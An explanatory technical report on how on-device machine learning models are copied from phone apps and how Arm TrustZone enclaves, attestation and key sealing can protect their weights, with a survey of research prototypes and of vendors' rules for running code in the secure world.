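# Trusted Execution Environments for Protecting Machine Learning Models on Phones

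## Why a model on a phone can be copied, and what hardware isolation is

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a device whose memory and computation the main operating system cannot read or alter. Phones have long used enclaves, mostly for small jobs such as guarding encryption keys or checking fingerprints. A newer proposal is to run machine learning models inside them, so that people can use a model on their phones without being able to copy it.

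Many apps now run their models on the phone instead of on a server, which keeps the user's data on the phone and lets the app work without a connection. This is riskier for the company that owns the model, because the model is then a file on somebody else's hardware, whereas a server sends customers only the model's answers.

### What the phone stores

A model has a structure, which is the series of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and weights, which are the learned numbers those operations use. Anyone who copies both can run the model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) reports that app developers usually package the structure and weights together with a specification of the inputs and outputs and helper files such as labels or a vocabulary. The package has a standard format, such as .tflite for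 Google's LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite) or .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that a model file is closer to a description than to ordinary software, which reaches the phone as machine instructions. A separate program, called an inference engine, reads the description and carries it out. Writing a fast engine for every chip takes a lot of work, so most developers use one of a few existing engines, most of which are open source. A thief therefore knows in advance what the file looks like and already has the software to run it. A TensorFlow Lite file, for instance, has the letters "TFL3" near its beginning.

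Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight as a small integer. This does not keep the weights secret either. The original weight is approximately *s*(*q* − *z*), where *q* is the stored integer, *s* is a scale and *z* is an offset. The engine needs *s* and *z*, so a thief can read them too.

Most models that researchers have taken from apps are small, typically under 30 megabytes, but far larger language models are arriving on personal devices. *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the startup PrismML had compressed a model with 27 billion weights into less than 4 gigabytes, or under 1.2 bits per weight on average. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reported that Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion weights and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Simon studied the model on a Mac without opening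 any model file, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. Such a licence deters researchers and honest companies but does not hide the weights.

### The parties and the attacker

Several companies can help make a phone before a model is installed on it. The chip maker designs the processor and builds in its first secret keys. The phone maker assembles the device and installs the low-level software that starts it. The operating system vendor supplies Android or iOS. Apple fills all three roles for the iPhone, while an Android phone may combine the work of three different companies.

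The app developer comes later and has much less control over the device. Many developers also buy their models from specialists, called model vendors. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of SenseTime and Face++, which sold software kits that included models for tasks such as face recognition. A third-party model is one that belongs to an app developer or model vendor rather than to the maker of the phone, its chip or its operating system.

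The last party is the user. Phone security normally protects the user from malicious apps and thieves, but a model's owner has to protect the model from the user. Anyone can install an app on their own phone and then jailbreak or root the phone, which means removing the restrictions that the operating system places on its owner. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes an enclave for language models, treats the user as untrusted for this reason. An attacker working on their own phone needs only a copy of the app and time. Huang and colleagues therefore consider attacks on a running model practical when the attacker uses their own device, and much more demanding when the target is someone else's phone.

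A model can be worth a lot of money. Sun and colleagues recorded that Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. They estimated that a comparable model would cost about $772,000 to develop, most of it a year's salary for five engineers. They acknowledge that this estimate, which uses salaries at large AI companies, is rough. A stolen model is also useful for fraud. Many of the models in their study checked that a live person was in front of the camera, and an attacker who has such a model can take their time searching for inputs that fool it.

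### Why encrypting the file is not enough

The obvious remedy is to encrypt the model file, and tools for this exist. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple's Core ML combines the standard AES-128 cipher with FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system. Speed is not a major obstacle. A Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds in tests by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) for *SoK*, an earlier survey of model theft.

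Encryption doesn't protect the model while the app is using it, because the inference engine does arithmetic on the actual weights and the app must first decrypt them into memory. A user with full control of the phone can read that memory. Downloading the model for each use instead of storing it doesn't prevent this, since the decrypted weights must still be in memory.

Guyomard and colleagues describe the usual way to copy a model. The attacker runs the app with Frida, a widely available tool that inserts code into running programs, and intercepts the function that passes the model to the inference engine. That function is easy to find because most engines are open source.

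Sun and colleagues built a tool, ModelXtractor, to extract models from an app's memory. By default, it waits until the app is about to release a large block of memory, because by then the app has finished loading and decrypting whatever the block contains. The tool then looks for signs of a model, such as the names of typical layers or a block exactly the same size as the encrypted file. Of the 15 extracted models they list in detail, 12 came from this default method.

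Extra layers of encryption did not help. One lending app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the researchers still recovered six blocks of model data from its memory. Another app, which detected malware, left its model readable but encrypted the list of the model's input features in an attempt to make the model useless to anyone else. The researchers intercepted the decryption of that list too.

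Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, would avoid the problem altogether, but Nayan and colleagues judge that it takes far too much computation for real applications. Obfuscation, which strips out names and rearranges the model to make it hard to understand, takes less computation, but a thief can often run an obfuscated model without understanding it.

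### How many apps leave their models open

Sun and colleagues made the first large count of protected and unprotected models, collecting 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. A tool called ModelXRay unpacked each app, searched its libraries for the names of known inference engines and picked out the likely model files. It recognised encrypted files by their entropy, which measures how unpredictable a file's bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files look random and score close to 8, while readable model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

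The search found 1,468 apps with models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. In the 360 Mobile Assistant store, 66% of apps with on-device models protected them, compared with 26% on Google Play.

The researchers then tried to extract models from 82 of the apps that appeared to use encryption. Many of these never ran a model during testing, often because they required a local phone number or bank account. The model ran in 29 apps, and the researchers extracted it from 18 of them. Their paper reports this as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%, and the rate excludes the apps in which they could not get the model to run. Because developers buy the same models from the same vendors, the extracted models appeared in 347 apps.

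Those figures are old, but later ones show no clear improvement. Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, 48.81% of which they could extract in readable form. Many of the models were duplicates. Of the roughly 3,000 distinct models, they could extract 33.83% in readable form.

More recently, *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 63,121 apps from Google Play for TensorFlow Lite models only. It found 403 apps with 1,345 readable models and only 21 encrypted ones. The search relied partly on standard file names, so it may well have missed encrypted models with unusual names, and the true share of readable models is probably lower.

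Large companies leave models readable too. Google's SafetyCore, an Android service introduced in November 2024, recognises nudity in images. On a Pixel 6 running Android 15, Guyomard and colleagues found its model just by searching the service's downloaded files for the "TFL3" marker.

The evidence on encrypted models is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues tried ModelXtractor on 10 of them and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran the model, and the tool had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory. In the THEMIS study, the same approach recovered 33% of the encrypted models. Adding a step that traced the app's function calls and filled in missing information about the model raised the rate to 90%, or 19 of the 21. A failed attempt with one tool is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Encryption makes copying slower, especially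 where a developer has written an unusual cipher or engine, and it prevents thieves from copying models by the thousand. It gives much less protection to a single valuable model if someone is willing to work on it for a week.

Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 major vendors and heard back from five. One had not known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely.

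### Privilege levels and page tables

Hardware isolation is designed to protect a model's weights while they are in memory, when encryption no longer protects them. Without isolation, a phone's user can read that memory.

Nearly all phones use Arm processors, which have four levels of privilege, called exception levels. *AArch64 Exception Handling* (2016) describes the typical arrangement. Ordinary apps run at EL0, the least privileged level. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at EL1. EL2 is for a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems at once and keeps them separate. EL3 is for the lowest-level firmware, including the secure monitor, which is the most privileged software on the chip.

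The kernel keeps apps apart with page tables. Each app uses virtual addresses, and the processor looks up each address in the app's table to find the corresponding physical page, a small fixed-size block of the phone's memory. If an app puts decrypted weights in physical page 700, other apps cannot read them because their tables have no entry for that page. But the kernel writes all the tables and can add such an entry at any time, so a user who controls the kernel can read any app's memory.

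Arm's *Learn the Architecture* guides describe a further step for virtual machines, called stage-2 translation. The kernel's tables lead only to an intermediate address, and the hypervisor at EL2 writes a second set of tables that converts this address into the physical one. If the hypervisor leaves page 700 out of Android's second set of tables, the Android kernel cannot reach the weights, whatever it writes in its own tables. Protected virtual machines depend on this mechanism.

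### Devices that read memory directly

These page tables restrict only the main processor. Cameras, storage controllers and accelerators (the graphics and neural processors that speed up models) can read and write memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the main processor. Without a further check, an attacker who controlled the kernel could instruct one of these devices to copy page 700 to memory the kernel can read.

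An IOMMU, which Arm calls an SMMU, limits the memory that each device can access, roughly as page tables do for programs. This protection works only if the attacker cannot change the IOMMU's settings, so a design that hides memory from the kernel must also prevent the kernel from changing the relevant settings.

This matters in practice for models because many of them need an accelerator to run at a reasonable speed. In the 2020 study, 797 of the 1,468 apps with on-device models used the graphics processor (GPU). Phone chips also have unified memory, which the main processor and the GPU share, so weights the GPU is using are in the same memory as everything else.

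### The two worlds of TrustZone

Most enclaves on Arm phones rely on a feature called TrustZone. According to Arm's *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*, reposted by Design & Reuse (2018), TrustZone dates from 2003 and separates a chip into a normal world and a secure world. Android and its apps run in the normal world. The secure world has its own small operating system and runs trusted applications, which are programs signed by a party the device accepts. Hardware prevents software in the normal world from using the secure world's resources. This separation covers the processor, memory, peripherals and the connections between them.

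The worlds and the exception levels are separate matters, as the following table shows.

| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Ordinary apps | Trusted applications |
| EL1 | Android's kernel | Small secure operating system |
| EL2 | Hypervisor | Secure hypervisor, on newer chips |
| EL3 | None | Secure monitor |

Android's kernel is highly privileged within the normal world, but it cannot access secure memory. It can reach the secure world only by calling the secure monitor, which switches the processor to that world. Trusted Firmware publishes a reference version of the monitor that manufacturers can adapt to their chips.

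Older teaching material such as *ARMv8-A Architecture Overview* places EL2 only in the normal world. Arm added secure EL2 with Armv8.4 because secure worlds by then held code from several vendors, which was hard to isolate and audit.

### Trusted computing base and attestation

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its protection to hold. For a model in an ordinary app, the TCB includes the whole Android kernel, which a determined user can take over. For a model in the secure world, it consists mainly of the chip, the secure monitor, the secure operating system and the trusted application that runs the model. A smaller TCB leaves fewer places for mistakes, but every addition, such as a large inference engine or a GPU driver, makes it bigger. Even a small TCB doesn't guarantee protection. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*,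 a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note that numerous studies have demonstrated ways around such isolation.

A model vendor needs a way to check remotely that an enclave exists, because a user could write a laptop program that imitates a phone's enclave and requests the model. Attestation provides this check: the device signs a statement of which software runs in the enclave, and the vendor can verify that statement remotely.

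In a typical scheme, the vendor's server sends the device a fresh random number. The device computes a digital fingerprint of the enclave's software and signs it, together with the number, using a secret key whose origin the chip maker or phone maker can vouch for. The random number prevents the user from reusing an old response. The server releases the key that decrypts the model only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the one it expects. An imitation on a laptop fails the check because it has no genuine device key. The vendor no longer has to trust the user, but it must trust the companies that made the phone and its chip, and it needs their permission to put a program in the enclave.

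## How a TrustZone enclave keeps a model secret

A TrustZone enclave keeps a model secret by ensuring that Android has only an encrypted copy of the weights and never has the key. Android still downloads and stores the model file, and later passes the model's answer to an app.

*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) describes a full protocol for keeping a model secret on Arm chips, using the example of a vendor that supplies a speech recognition model. The prototype is now dated, but its steps still illustrate the process clearly. Its enclave runs under SANCTUARY, a research design that uses TrustZone's memory controls to isolate an enclave on the normal-world side. This is unusual, but the rest of the protocol would be much the same for a trusted application in the secure world.

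### Secure boot

An attacker who could replace the secure world's software before the phone started would defeat every later protection. Arm's TrustZone guide describes a chain of trust that prevents this, in which each program checks the next one before running it. The first program is in read-only memory inside the chip, where the user cannot change it. It loads and checks a second program from the phone's storage. The second program sets up the main memory, then loads and checks the secure operating system and the software that starts Android.

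These checks rely on the manufacturer's digital signature. Storage inside the chip is expensive, so the chip usually holds only a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the manufacturer's public key. The manufacturer writes this hash into fuses, which nobody can rewrite. Fuses also hold a random secret key unique to each chip, so breaking into one phone does not expose the others. A counter that can only go up records firmware updates, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw.

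Chips also have debugging features that engineers use during development, and these could expose the secure world. A separate signal controls secure-world debugging, which manufacturers can permanently disable by blowing a fuse before they sell the phone.

Secure boot only ensures that the software protecting the model is the software the manufacturer approved. It doesn't hide the firmware, which the normal world can read. If the secure operating system fails its check, the manufacturer can let the phone start without it, but a protected model then won't run.

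### Dividing memory and devices

A TrustZone chip has two physical address spaces, secure and non-secure. In effect, every memory request carries an extra bit that shows which space it is for. Secure-world software can make both kinds of request, but normal-world software can make only non-secure ones, whatever its page tables contain.

Both worlds normally share the same memory chips, so a TrustZone address space controller (TZASC) records which parts are secure and checks requests on their way to memory. According to Microchip, one such controller has a default region and up to eight programmable regions, each with a start address, an end address and a security setting. Only secure requests can change these settings.

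Suppose the decrypted weights are in physical page 700, in a region the secure world has marked as secure. A user who controls the Android kernel can still add page 700 to an app's page table. But the app's read request is non-secure, so the controller returns an error instead of the weights. The processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used memory, also record each copy's address space, so a non-secure request never matches a secure copy.

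The same rule must apply to devices that use direct memory access. Some devices were not designed for TrustZone and don't label their requests correctly. The chip's designer can hardwire the label, let secure software set it when the phone starts, or place an SMMU between the device and memory. *TZ-LLM* describes an arrangement in which the TZASC also controls each device's access, and only secure devices can reach secure memory.

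Android could still misuse a device that has such access. Software controls most devices by reading and writing addresses reserved for them. The TrustZone protection controller (TZPC) blocks the normal world from using those addresses for secure devices. For instance, if the TZPC assigns a microphone to the secure world, Android cannot operate it or collect a recording from it directly.

### Calls and interrupts

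To query the enclave, an app calls a library, which puts the request in memory that both worlds can read and then calls a driver in the Android kernel. The driver executes a secure monitor call (SMC), an instruction that takes the processor into the secure monitor and that ordinary apps cannot execute. Trusted Firmware-A's *Firmware Design*, which documents the reference secure monitor, specifies the same instruction for the monitor's own services.

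The monitor saves Android's registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. It then switches the processor to the secure state and restores the secure world's registers. Because the two worlds share most registers, the monitor must also swap their contents when it returns to Android. Otherwise, Android could read whatever the model had just been computing.

The shared memory is non-secure, because the normal world can't read any other kind. Android can therefore read, change, or forge requests. Arm advises that secure software treat every incoming request as possibly malicious.

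Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, also cause switches between worlds. An interrupt controller assigns each source to the secure or normal world, and only secure software can change the assignment. In one typical configuration, an interrupt for the world already running goes straight to that world's operating system, while one for the other world goes to the monitor. If someone touches the screen while the enclave is working, the monitor saves the enclave's registers before Android handles the touch. Some systems instead notify the secure operating system first, so that it can stop at a convenient point.

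Android usually controls when the secure world gets processor time. It can therefore record when the enclave runs and for how long, and it can block the enclave from running. Blocking it makes the model unavailable but does not reveal the weights.

### Attestation, key exchange and delivery

The first phase of Offline Model Guard prepares the enclave. The enclave's program contains an inference engine but no model or secrets, so the vendor can publish its source code. SANCTUARY copies the program into memory, locks Android out of that memory and computes a hash of its contents. If Android changed the program before this point, the hash will be different.

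SANCTUARY then gives the enclave a public key and a matching private key. A certificate links them to the device's maker, much as a website's certificate links its keys to a recognised authority. Signing the hash with the private key produces an attestation report. The user receives one copy, and the enclave sends another to the vendor over an encrypted connection. Android carries this traffic, but the encryption hides everything except its size and timing.

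Wang and Oswald (2024) point out in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that TrustZone has no built-in remote attestation. A phone maker or a design such as SANCTUARY has to add it.

If the report is correct, the vendor derives an encryption key, *K*<sub>U</sub>, from the enclave's public key and a nonce (a value intended for a single use). This key is specific to one enclave and one version of the model. Anyone may know the public key, so *K*<sub>U</sub> is secret only if the vendor keeps the nonce or some other input secret. The vendor encrypts the model with *K*<sub>U</sub> and sends it to the enclave, which saves it in the phone's ordinary storage, where Android can copy it but cannot decrypt it.

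In the second phase, the vendor checks that the user's licence is valid and sends *K*<sub>U</sub> over a secure connection, and the enclave decrypts the model. The vendor can withhold the key if the licence has expired. Each new version of the model has a new nonce and therefore a new key, so a user cannot substitute an old encrypted file for the current one.

With Offline Model Guard, the phone needs a connection to get the vendor's key whenever it initialises the enclave, for example after a restart. Queries after that work offline.

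Key encapsulation is another way to transfer the key. The vendor uses the enclave's public key to wrap a fresh secret that only the matching private key can unwrap. GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification*, the standard programming interface for trusted applications, has gained functions for this since its July 2021 version.

### Sealing the key to the phone

An enclave that must start without a connection has to keep the model's key on the phone. It can do so by sealing, which means encrypting the key so that only the secure world of that particular phone can recover it. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* explains how OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, does this. It starts with the chip's hardware unique key and derives two more keys:

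device storage key = HMAC-SHA256(hardware unique key, chip ID and a fixed text)

application storage key = HMAC-SHA256(device storage key, application's ID)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a secret key with other data to produce a value from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. For each new file, OP-TEE also creates a random file key. It encrypts the contents with the file key, encrypts the file key with the application storage key, and stores both results together.

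If the user copies the sealed file to another phone, decryption fails because that phone has a different hardware unique key. A different trusted application on the same phone has a different ID, so it cannot derive the right key either. The device storage key stays in secure memory. *TZ-LLM* similarly encrypts the model's key with a hardware-protected key, and the secure operating system gives the model's key only to the application that runs the model.

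The sealed files are in Android's file system, under numbers instead of names. Android can count, copy and delete them. It may also be able to restore an older version, which would matter if the file recorded how long a licence had left. To prevent this, OP-TEE needs a replay-protected memory block, a special area of the storage chip, and not every device has one it can use. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage*, which covers the company's Jetson boards, lists support for the AGX Orin series but not the Orin NX or Orin Nano.

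OP-TEE's documentation warns that its public code cannot read the hardware unique key on any platform, because chip makers keep the necessary details confidential. The code uses a constant key instead, which gives no protection against decryption or copying to another device. Each manufacturer has to add the code that reads the real key, so a vendor can't assume that sealing works just because a device runs OP-TEE.

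### Running the model

When the model starts, Android's file system reads the encrypted weights from storage and puts them in shared memory. The enclave decrypts them into secure memory. A compromised Android might supply altered data, so *TZ-LLM* verifies the data with checksums. The decrypted weights exist only in secure memory, where the TZASC keeps Android from reading them.

In Offline Model Guard, the user speaks into the microphone. The secure world collects the recording and writes it directly into memory it shares with the enclave. The enclave runs the model and can show the transcription to the user or pass it to an app. The weights and intermediate results stay in the enclave. Between recordings, SANCTUARY can return the processor core to Android while the memory stays locked, so the enclave doesn't have to load the model again. When the enclave closes, SANCTUARY clears its memory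 and the core's private cache before Android can use them.

Android can still see any answer sent to an app and time the computation. In TZ-LLM, it can also observe the duration of each job on the neural processor and the sizes of the blocks of weights, because the enclave has to request memory for them from Android. According to *TZ-LLM*, this may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

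### What the early prototypes could do

In *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues examined how a model might run as a trusted application under OP-TEE. The main obstacle was memory. At the time, OP-TEE fixed the amount of secure memory when the manufacturer built the software, and trusted applications could use only about 7 megabytes. MobileNet-v2, an image model designed for mobile devices, needed 630 megabytes.

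Their simplest remedy was to run one layer of the model at a time. The trusted application would decrypt a layer's weights, compute its output, discard the weights and load the next layer. Two fully connected layers of *n* neurons each have *n*² weights between them, which may still be too many. The application could then process only *s* neurons at a time and hold *s* × *n* weights, though it would still need all *n* outputs of the previous layer. Working in small pieces is slower because processors multiply large blocks of numbers more efficiently.

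The researchers estimated the cost of the layer-by-layer method on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer, running OP-TEE 3.5.0. Their model was LeNet, a recogniser of handwritten digits with 11 layers and less than 200 kilobytes of data. It took 8.23 milliseconds in the normal world. A switch between worlds took 75.1 microseconds on average, and decryption took 163.7 nanoseconds per block. Allowing two switches per layer, they calculated the extra time as:

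11 × 2 × 75.1 µs + 191,790 × 163.7 ns ≈ 33.05 ms

The model would then take about five times as long. This estimate may be much too high, because it counts the time to decrypt a full block for each of the 191,790 bytes, while a block in the common AES cipher holds 16 bytes. If these were AES blocks, the extra time would be only about 3.6 milliseconds. The researchers also measured the model's computation only in the normal world, so they did not test a complete protected model.

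The Raspberry Pi could not have protected a model because it had no TZASC to separate the two worlds' memory and no hardware for storing keys securely. VanNostrand and colleagues wrote that a real product would need remote attestation, a separate key for every combination of device and model, and hardware-backed secure boot, which requires the phone maker's cooperation.

Offline Model Guard provided the keys and the attestation a year later. Bayerl and colleagues tested it on a HiKey 960, a development board whose eight processor cores and 3 gigabytes of memory made it similar to phones of the time. They could not use an ordinary phone because most manufacturers restrict developers' access to TrustZone.

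The tested model recognised ten spoken words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", and was only about 49 kilobytes. It identified 75% of 100 one-second recordings correctly, with or without protection. Processing the whole set took 387 milliseconds with protection and 379 without, a difference of about 2%. These times exclude collecting sound from the microphone, which requires a switch to the secure world. That switch takes about 0.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a one-second recording.

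The results show that isolation does not have to slow the arithmetic itself, but they provide little evidence about larger models. The researchers argued that their design had no inherent memory limit and could run a full dictation model, but they did not test one. *TZ-LLM* has since run language models of up to about 8 gigabytes in the secure world, where memory and loading time become the main difficulties.

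### The guarantee and its limits

The following table sets out what a correctly built TrustZone enclave guarantees about the weights when an attacker controls Android, including its kernel.

| Where the weights are | Are they secret? | What protects them | What Android can still see or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest, in the phone's storage | Yes, if the key is sealed to the phone or stays with the vendor | Encryption | See the file's size; copy or delete it; sometimes restore an older version |
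| In transit, from the vendor's server | Yes, if the vendor checks the attestation before releasing the key | Encryption that ends inside the enclave | See the size and timing of messages; block them |
| In use, in secure memory | Yes, if all secure-world software that can reach the weights is correct | TZASC, TZPC, secure monitor and secure operating system | Time the computation; see memory requests and any answers passed to apps; stop the enclave |

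All three rows depend on genuine hardware that the manufacturer has configured correctly, and on software in the trusted computing base having no exploitable flaw. Wang and Oswald include the program that starts the secure world in that base. *TZ-LLM* does not trust the other applications in the secure world and relies on the secure operating system to keep them apart.

Wang and Oswald note that TrustZone has no formal threat model. Each design therefore has to specify which attacks it covers. Bayerl and colleagues exclude hardware attacks, such as measuring physical signals from the chip to extract keys. VanNostrand and colleagues also exclude these, along with attacks that infer secrets from timing and mistakes that cause a trusted application to reveal its own data.

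Excluding physical attacks is questionable when the likely thief owns the phone. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so anyone who can read the memory chips directly can read the weights. Arm recommends keeping the most sensitive data in memory inside the processor chip, but this is typically limited to a couple of hundred kilobytes. The 49-kilobyte speech model might have fitted there, but a language model could not.

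### Privacy and correct answers

Keeping the weights secret protects the vendor, but it does not automatically keep the user's data private or ensure that the app receives the right answer.

If an app takes a photograph through Android and sends it to an enclave, a compromised Android can read the photograph, though not the model. Offline Model Guard also protects the user's recordings, but only because the microphone's data goes through the secure world rather than Android. An attestation report also lets the user check which program will process her voice. The model's answer is private only until the enclave gives it to an ordinary app.

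Correctness also depends on what happens outside the enclave. Attestation shows that the right program started, and isolation prevents Android from changing the program or its weights afterwards. But Android can supply a false input, such as a recorded video in place of a live image, or change the answer before the app reads it. In a bank's face check, a user could change "no match" to "match" without touching the model. To prevent both attacks, the enclave would have to take the picture from a camera that the secure world controls and sign its answer, and the bank would have to check the signature on its own server.

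## Who may run code in the secure world

Any developer can publish an Android app, but running a program in a phone's secure world requires permission from the companies behind the phone. Most model vendors don't have this permission, so they can't use the secure world to protect their models, however well that protection works.

### Signatures and agreements

Android developers can sign ordinary apps with keys they generate themselves, but a trusted application needs a signature from a party already approved by the companies that built the phone.

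Some trusted applications are part of the same signed software image as the secure operating system, so secure boot checks them when the phone starts. Others are separate files in Android's storage. When an app needs one of these, Android passes the file to the secure operating system, which checks its signature against a public key it already holds and refuses to run it if the check fails. OP-TEE supports this method using a public key that the manufacturer builds into it, so only the holder of the matching private key can sign trusted applications for that phone.

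A developer may have to deal with several companies. The supplier of the secure operating system provides the development kit, the holder of the signing key approves the finished program, and the phone maker may have to load it or include it in an update.

GlobalPlatform, the industry body behind the standard programming interface, has also published a framework for managing trusted applications on phones already in use. Under this framework, the company that controls an enclave can authorize another company to install its own programs there, but the framework does not require this.

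### Terms on the main systems

Google's secure operating system, Trusty, has the strictest stated rules. According to Android's *Trusty TEE*, a single party develops all of a device's Trusty applications and packages them with the Trusty kernel into one image, whose signature the phone checks at startup. Trusty does not support third-party applications. Google's Pixel phones use Trusty, and other manufacturers can adopt it for free.

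In a security document for the Snapdragon 865 phone chip, Qualcomm (2021) described an "open environment" that could accept new trusted applications after the phone's sale. But Qualcomm delivers its secure-world system to phone makers as ready-built files, and the phone maker must load the applications the system needs. Outside developers also need Qualcomm's permission to write trusted applications. Qualcomm's *Develop trusted and client applications*, which covers its Linux software for embedded devices, limits this work, the sample code and the detailed security guide to licensed users with authorised access.

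Samsung and Huawei have written secure operating systems, TEEGRIS and iTrustee, for phones that use their own chips, and each company decides which programs its system accepts. Trustonic, which supplies phone makers with a system called Kinibi, has been more open to outsiders and has sold access to app companies. An app company still needs a contract with Trustonic, and its trusted application runs only on phones that have Kinibi.

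### Why phone makers restrict entry

Phone makers have a good security reason for these rules. TrustZone's hardware keeps Android out of the secure world, but it does not separate one trusted application from another. The secure operating system does that with page tables, much as Android's kernel separates ordinary apps. An attacker who uses a flaw in one trusted application to take over the secure operating system can read every other trusted application's memory. They can also read Android's memory, because secure-world software has access to both worlds. A bug in one company's face-recognition program could expose another company's payment keys.

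*SANCTUARY* (Brasser, Gens and colleagues, 2019) lists published attacks on secure-world software from every year between 2014 and 2017, affecting phones and chips from several manufacturers. It also cites an analysis in which Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, blamed weak isolation between trusted applications, the growing amount of trusted code and the secure world's extensive privileges.

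The Android documentation gives a similar reason for caution: each new application adds to the trusted computing base, and trusted applications can use the device's secrets.

Adding a machine learning model to the secure world is especially risky because the model needs a large inference engine that must process whatever input Android sends. An attacker who controls Android can send that engine malformed images or recordings until one triggers a bug. Bayerl and colleagues cited the weak isolation in the secure world as a reason to run their speech model in a SANCTUARY enclave instead.

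The phone's user benefits from the restriction too. Security software running in Android cannot inspect the secure world, so it would not detect a malicious trusted application reading the user's messages. A phone maker that let in a model vendor's program would expose all its customers to this risk for one company's benefit. It would want to examine the program first, and Brasser and colleagues note that such assessments are expensive for both sides.

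### The developers' case

Brasser and colleagues argue that the restrictions have kept useful services off phones. More than a decade after TrustZone was introduced, device vendors were still using it mainly for their own purposes. They offered other developers a few fixed services, such as key storage, but developers could not use these to protect their own code and data. The cost of getting access to the secure world was especially hard on small companies.

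Few prices are public. On Arm's community forum, a developer called Lee reported that one enclave supplier wanted tens of thousands of euros for its developer programme and development kit. This is a single undated anecdote, but *Open-TEE* (2015), which presented a software imitation of an enclave for developers to practise on, also described the official development kits as often proprietary or expensive. Debugging required either costly hardware tools or primitive methods, such as having the program print messages as it ran.

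According to the Android documentation, every secure operating system has its own way of deploying trusted applications, which can be a problem for developers who want to support every Android device. Even one model of phone can require two versions of an application. Samsung sold the Galaxy S24 with its own chip in some countries and a Qualcomm chip in others, and the two have different secure operating systems. GlobalPlatform's standard interface helps developers reuse their source code, but they still have to build, test and get a signature for each version separately.

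Google proposes that phone makers adopt Trusty as a common system so that they and their partners would not have to rewrite trusted applications for each device. This would not help a model vendor as long as Trusty excludes third-party applications.

Researchers disagree about how much difference open access would make. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that TrustZone-based protection for models had not been adopted in practice, and attributed this mainly to TrustZone's technical limits. The secure world typically has little memory and no access to accelerators. Its specialised operating systems also cannot run the accelerator drivers that chip makers write for Android unless someone modifies or rewrites the drivers.

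Google's behaviour gives some support to this view. It controls the secure world on its Pixel phones but left SafetyCore's nudity-detection model readable in Android's storage. Protecting that model may not have been worth the effort, but the example shows that permission alone does not lead a company to use an enclave. A third-party vendor needs permission and also faces technical limits, so removing only one of these obstacles would not be enough.

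### What Apple allows

iPhones have a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave, which runs only Apple's software. An app can ask it to create a key and use that key to sign data or set up encryption, and the private key never leaves the Secure Enclave. The app cannot give it a program or a model to run.

A developer could use this service to seal a model's decryption key to one phone. But the app would still have to decrypt the model into ordinary memory, where a user who had jailbroken the phone could read the weights.

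Core ML's encrypted models have the same weakness. Nayan and colleagues compare Apple's scheme to the model encryption in Knox, Samsung's security platform. The app arrives with an encrypted model, which the phone decrypts into memory when the app starts to use it. The model then works like any unencrypted one. Apple does at least keep the key on its servers until the phone first needs it. Some Android developers have put the key in the app package, where an attacker can find it without running the app.

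Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025, lets apps send prompts to Apple's on-device language model and receive text or structured data in return. The developer has no model of their own to protect. The framework originally also let developers train an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that specialises Apple's model for a task. An adapter belongs to the developer, but the phone downloads it as a file and uses it outside the Secure Enclave, so it has no hardware protection from the phone's user.

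### What Android allows

Android offers a similar choice between using the platform's model and supplying one's own. Google's model, Gemini Nano, runs through a system service called AICore. Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026) explain in *Gemini Nano on device* that all the apps on a phone share one copy, which saves a lot of storage because the models Google ships total roughly 3 to 4 gigabytes. AICore processes each app's requests separately and does not keep the inputs or outputs.

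These measures protect the user's privacy from other apps, but they don't protect a developer's weights, because AICore runs Google's model and the developer supplies only the prompts. A company whose product is a better model than Google's therefore gains nothing from them. The service is also limited to recent, fairly expensive phones, such as the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 and comparable devices from other manufacturers. *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O* (Shi, May 2026) announced that the next version, Gemini Nano 4, would arrive on flagship phones later that year.

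For developers with their own models, Shi recommends LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running language models in apps. It accepts small language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose). Developers must distribute the model and test it on each type of phone, but they can support phones that AICore does not.

LiteRT-LM is an inference engine and provides no enclave, so a user who controls Android can copy the weights from the app's memory. The developer can encrypt the model file and keep the key in Android's hardware-backed storage, but this protects the weights no better than on an iPhone.

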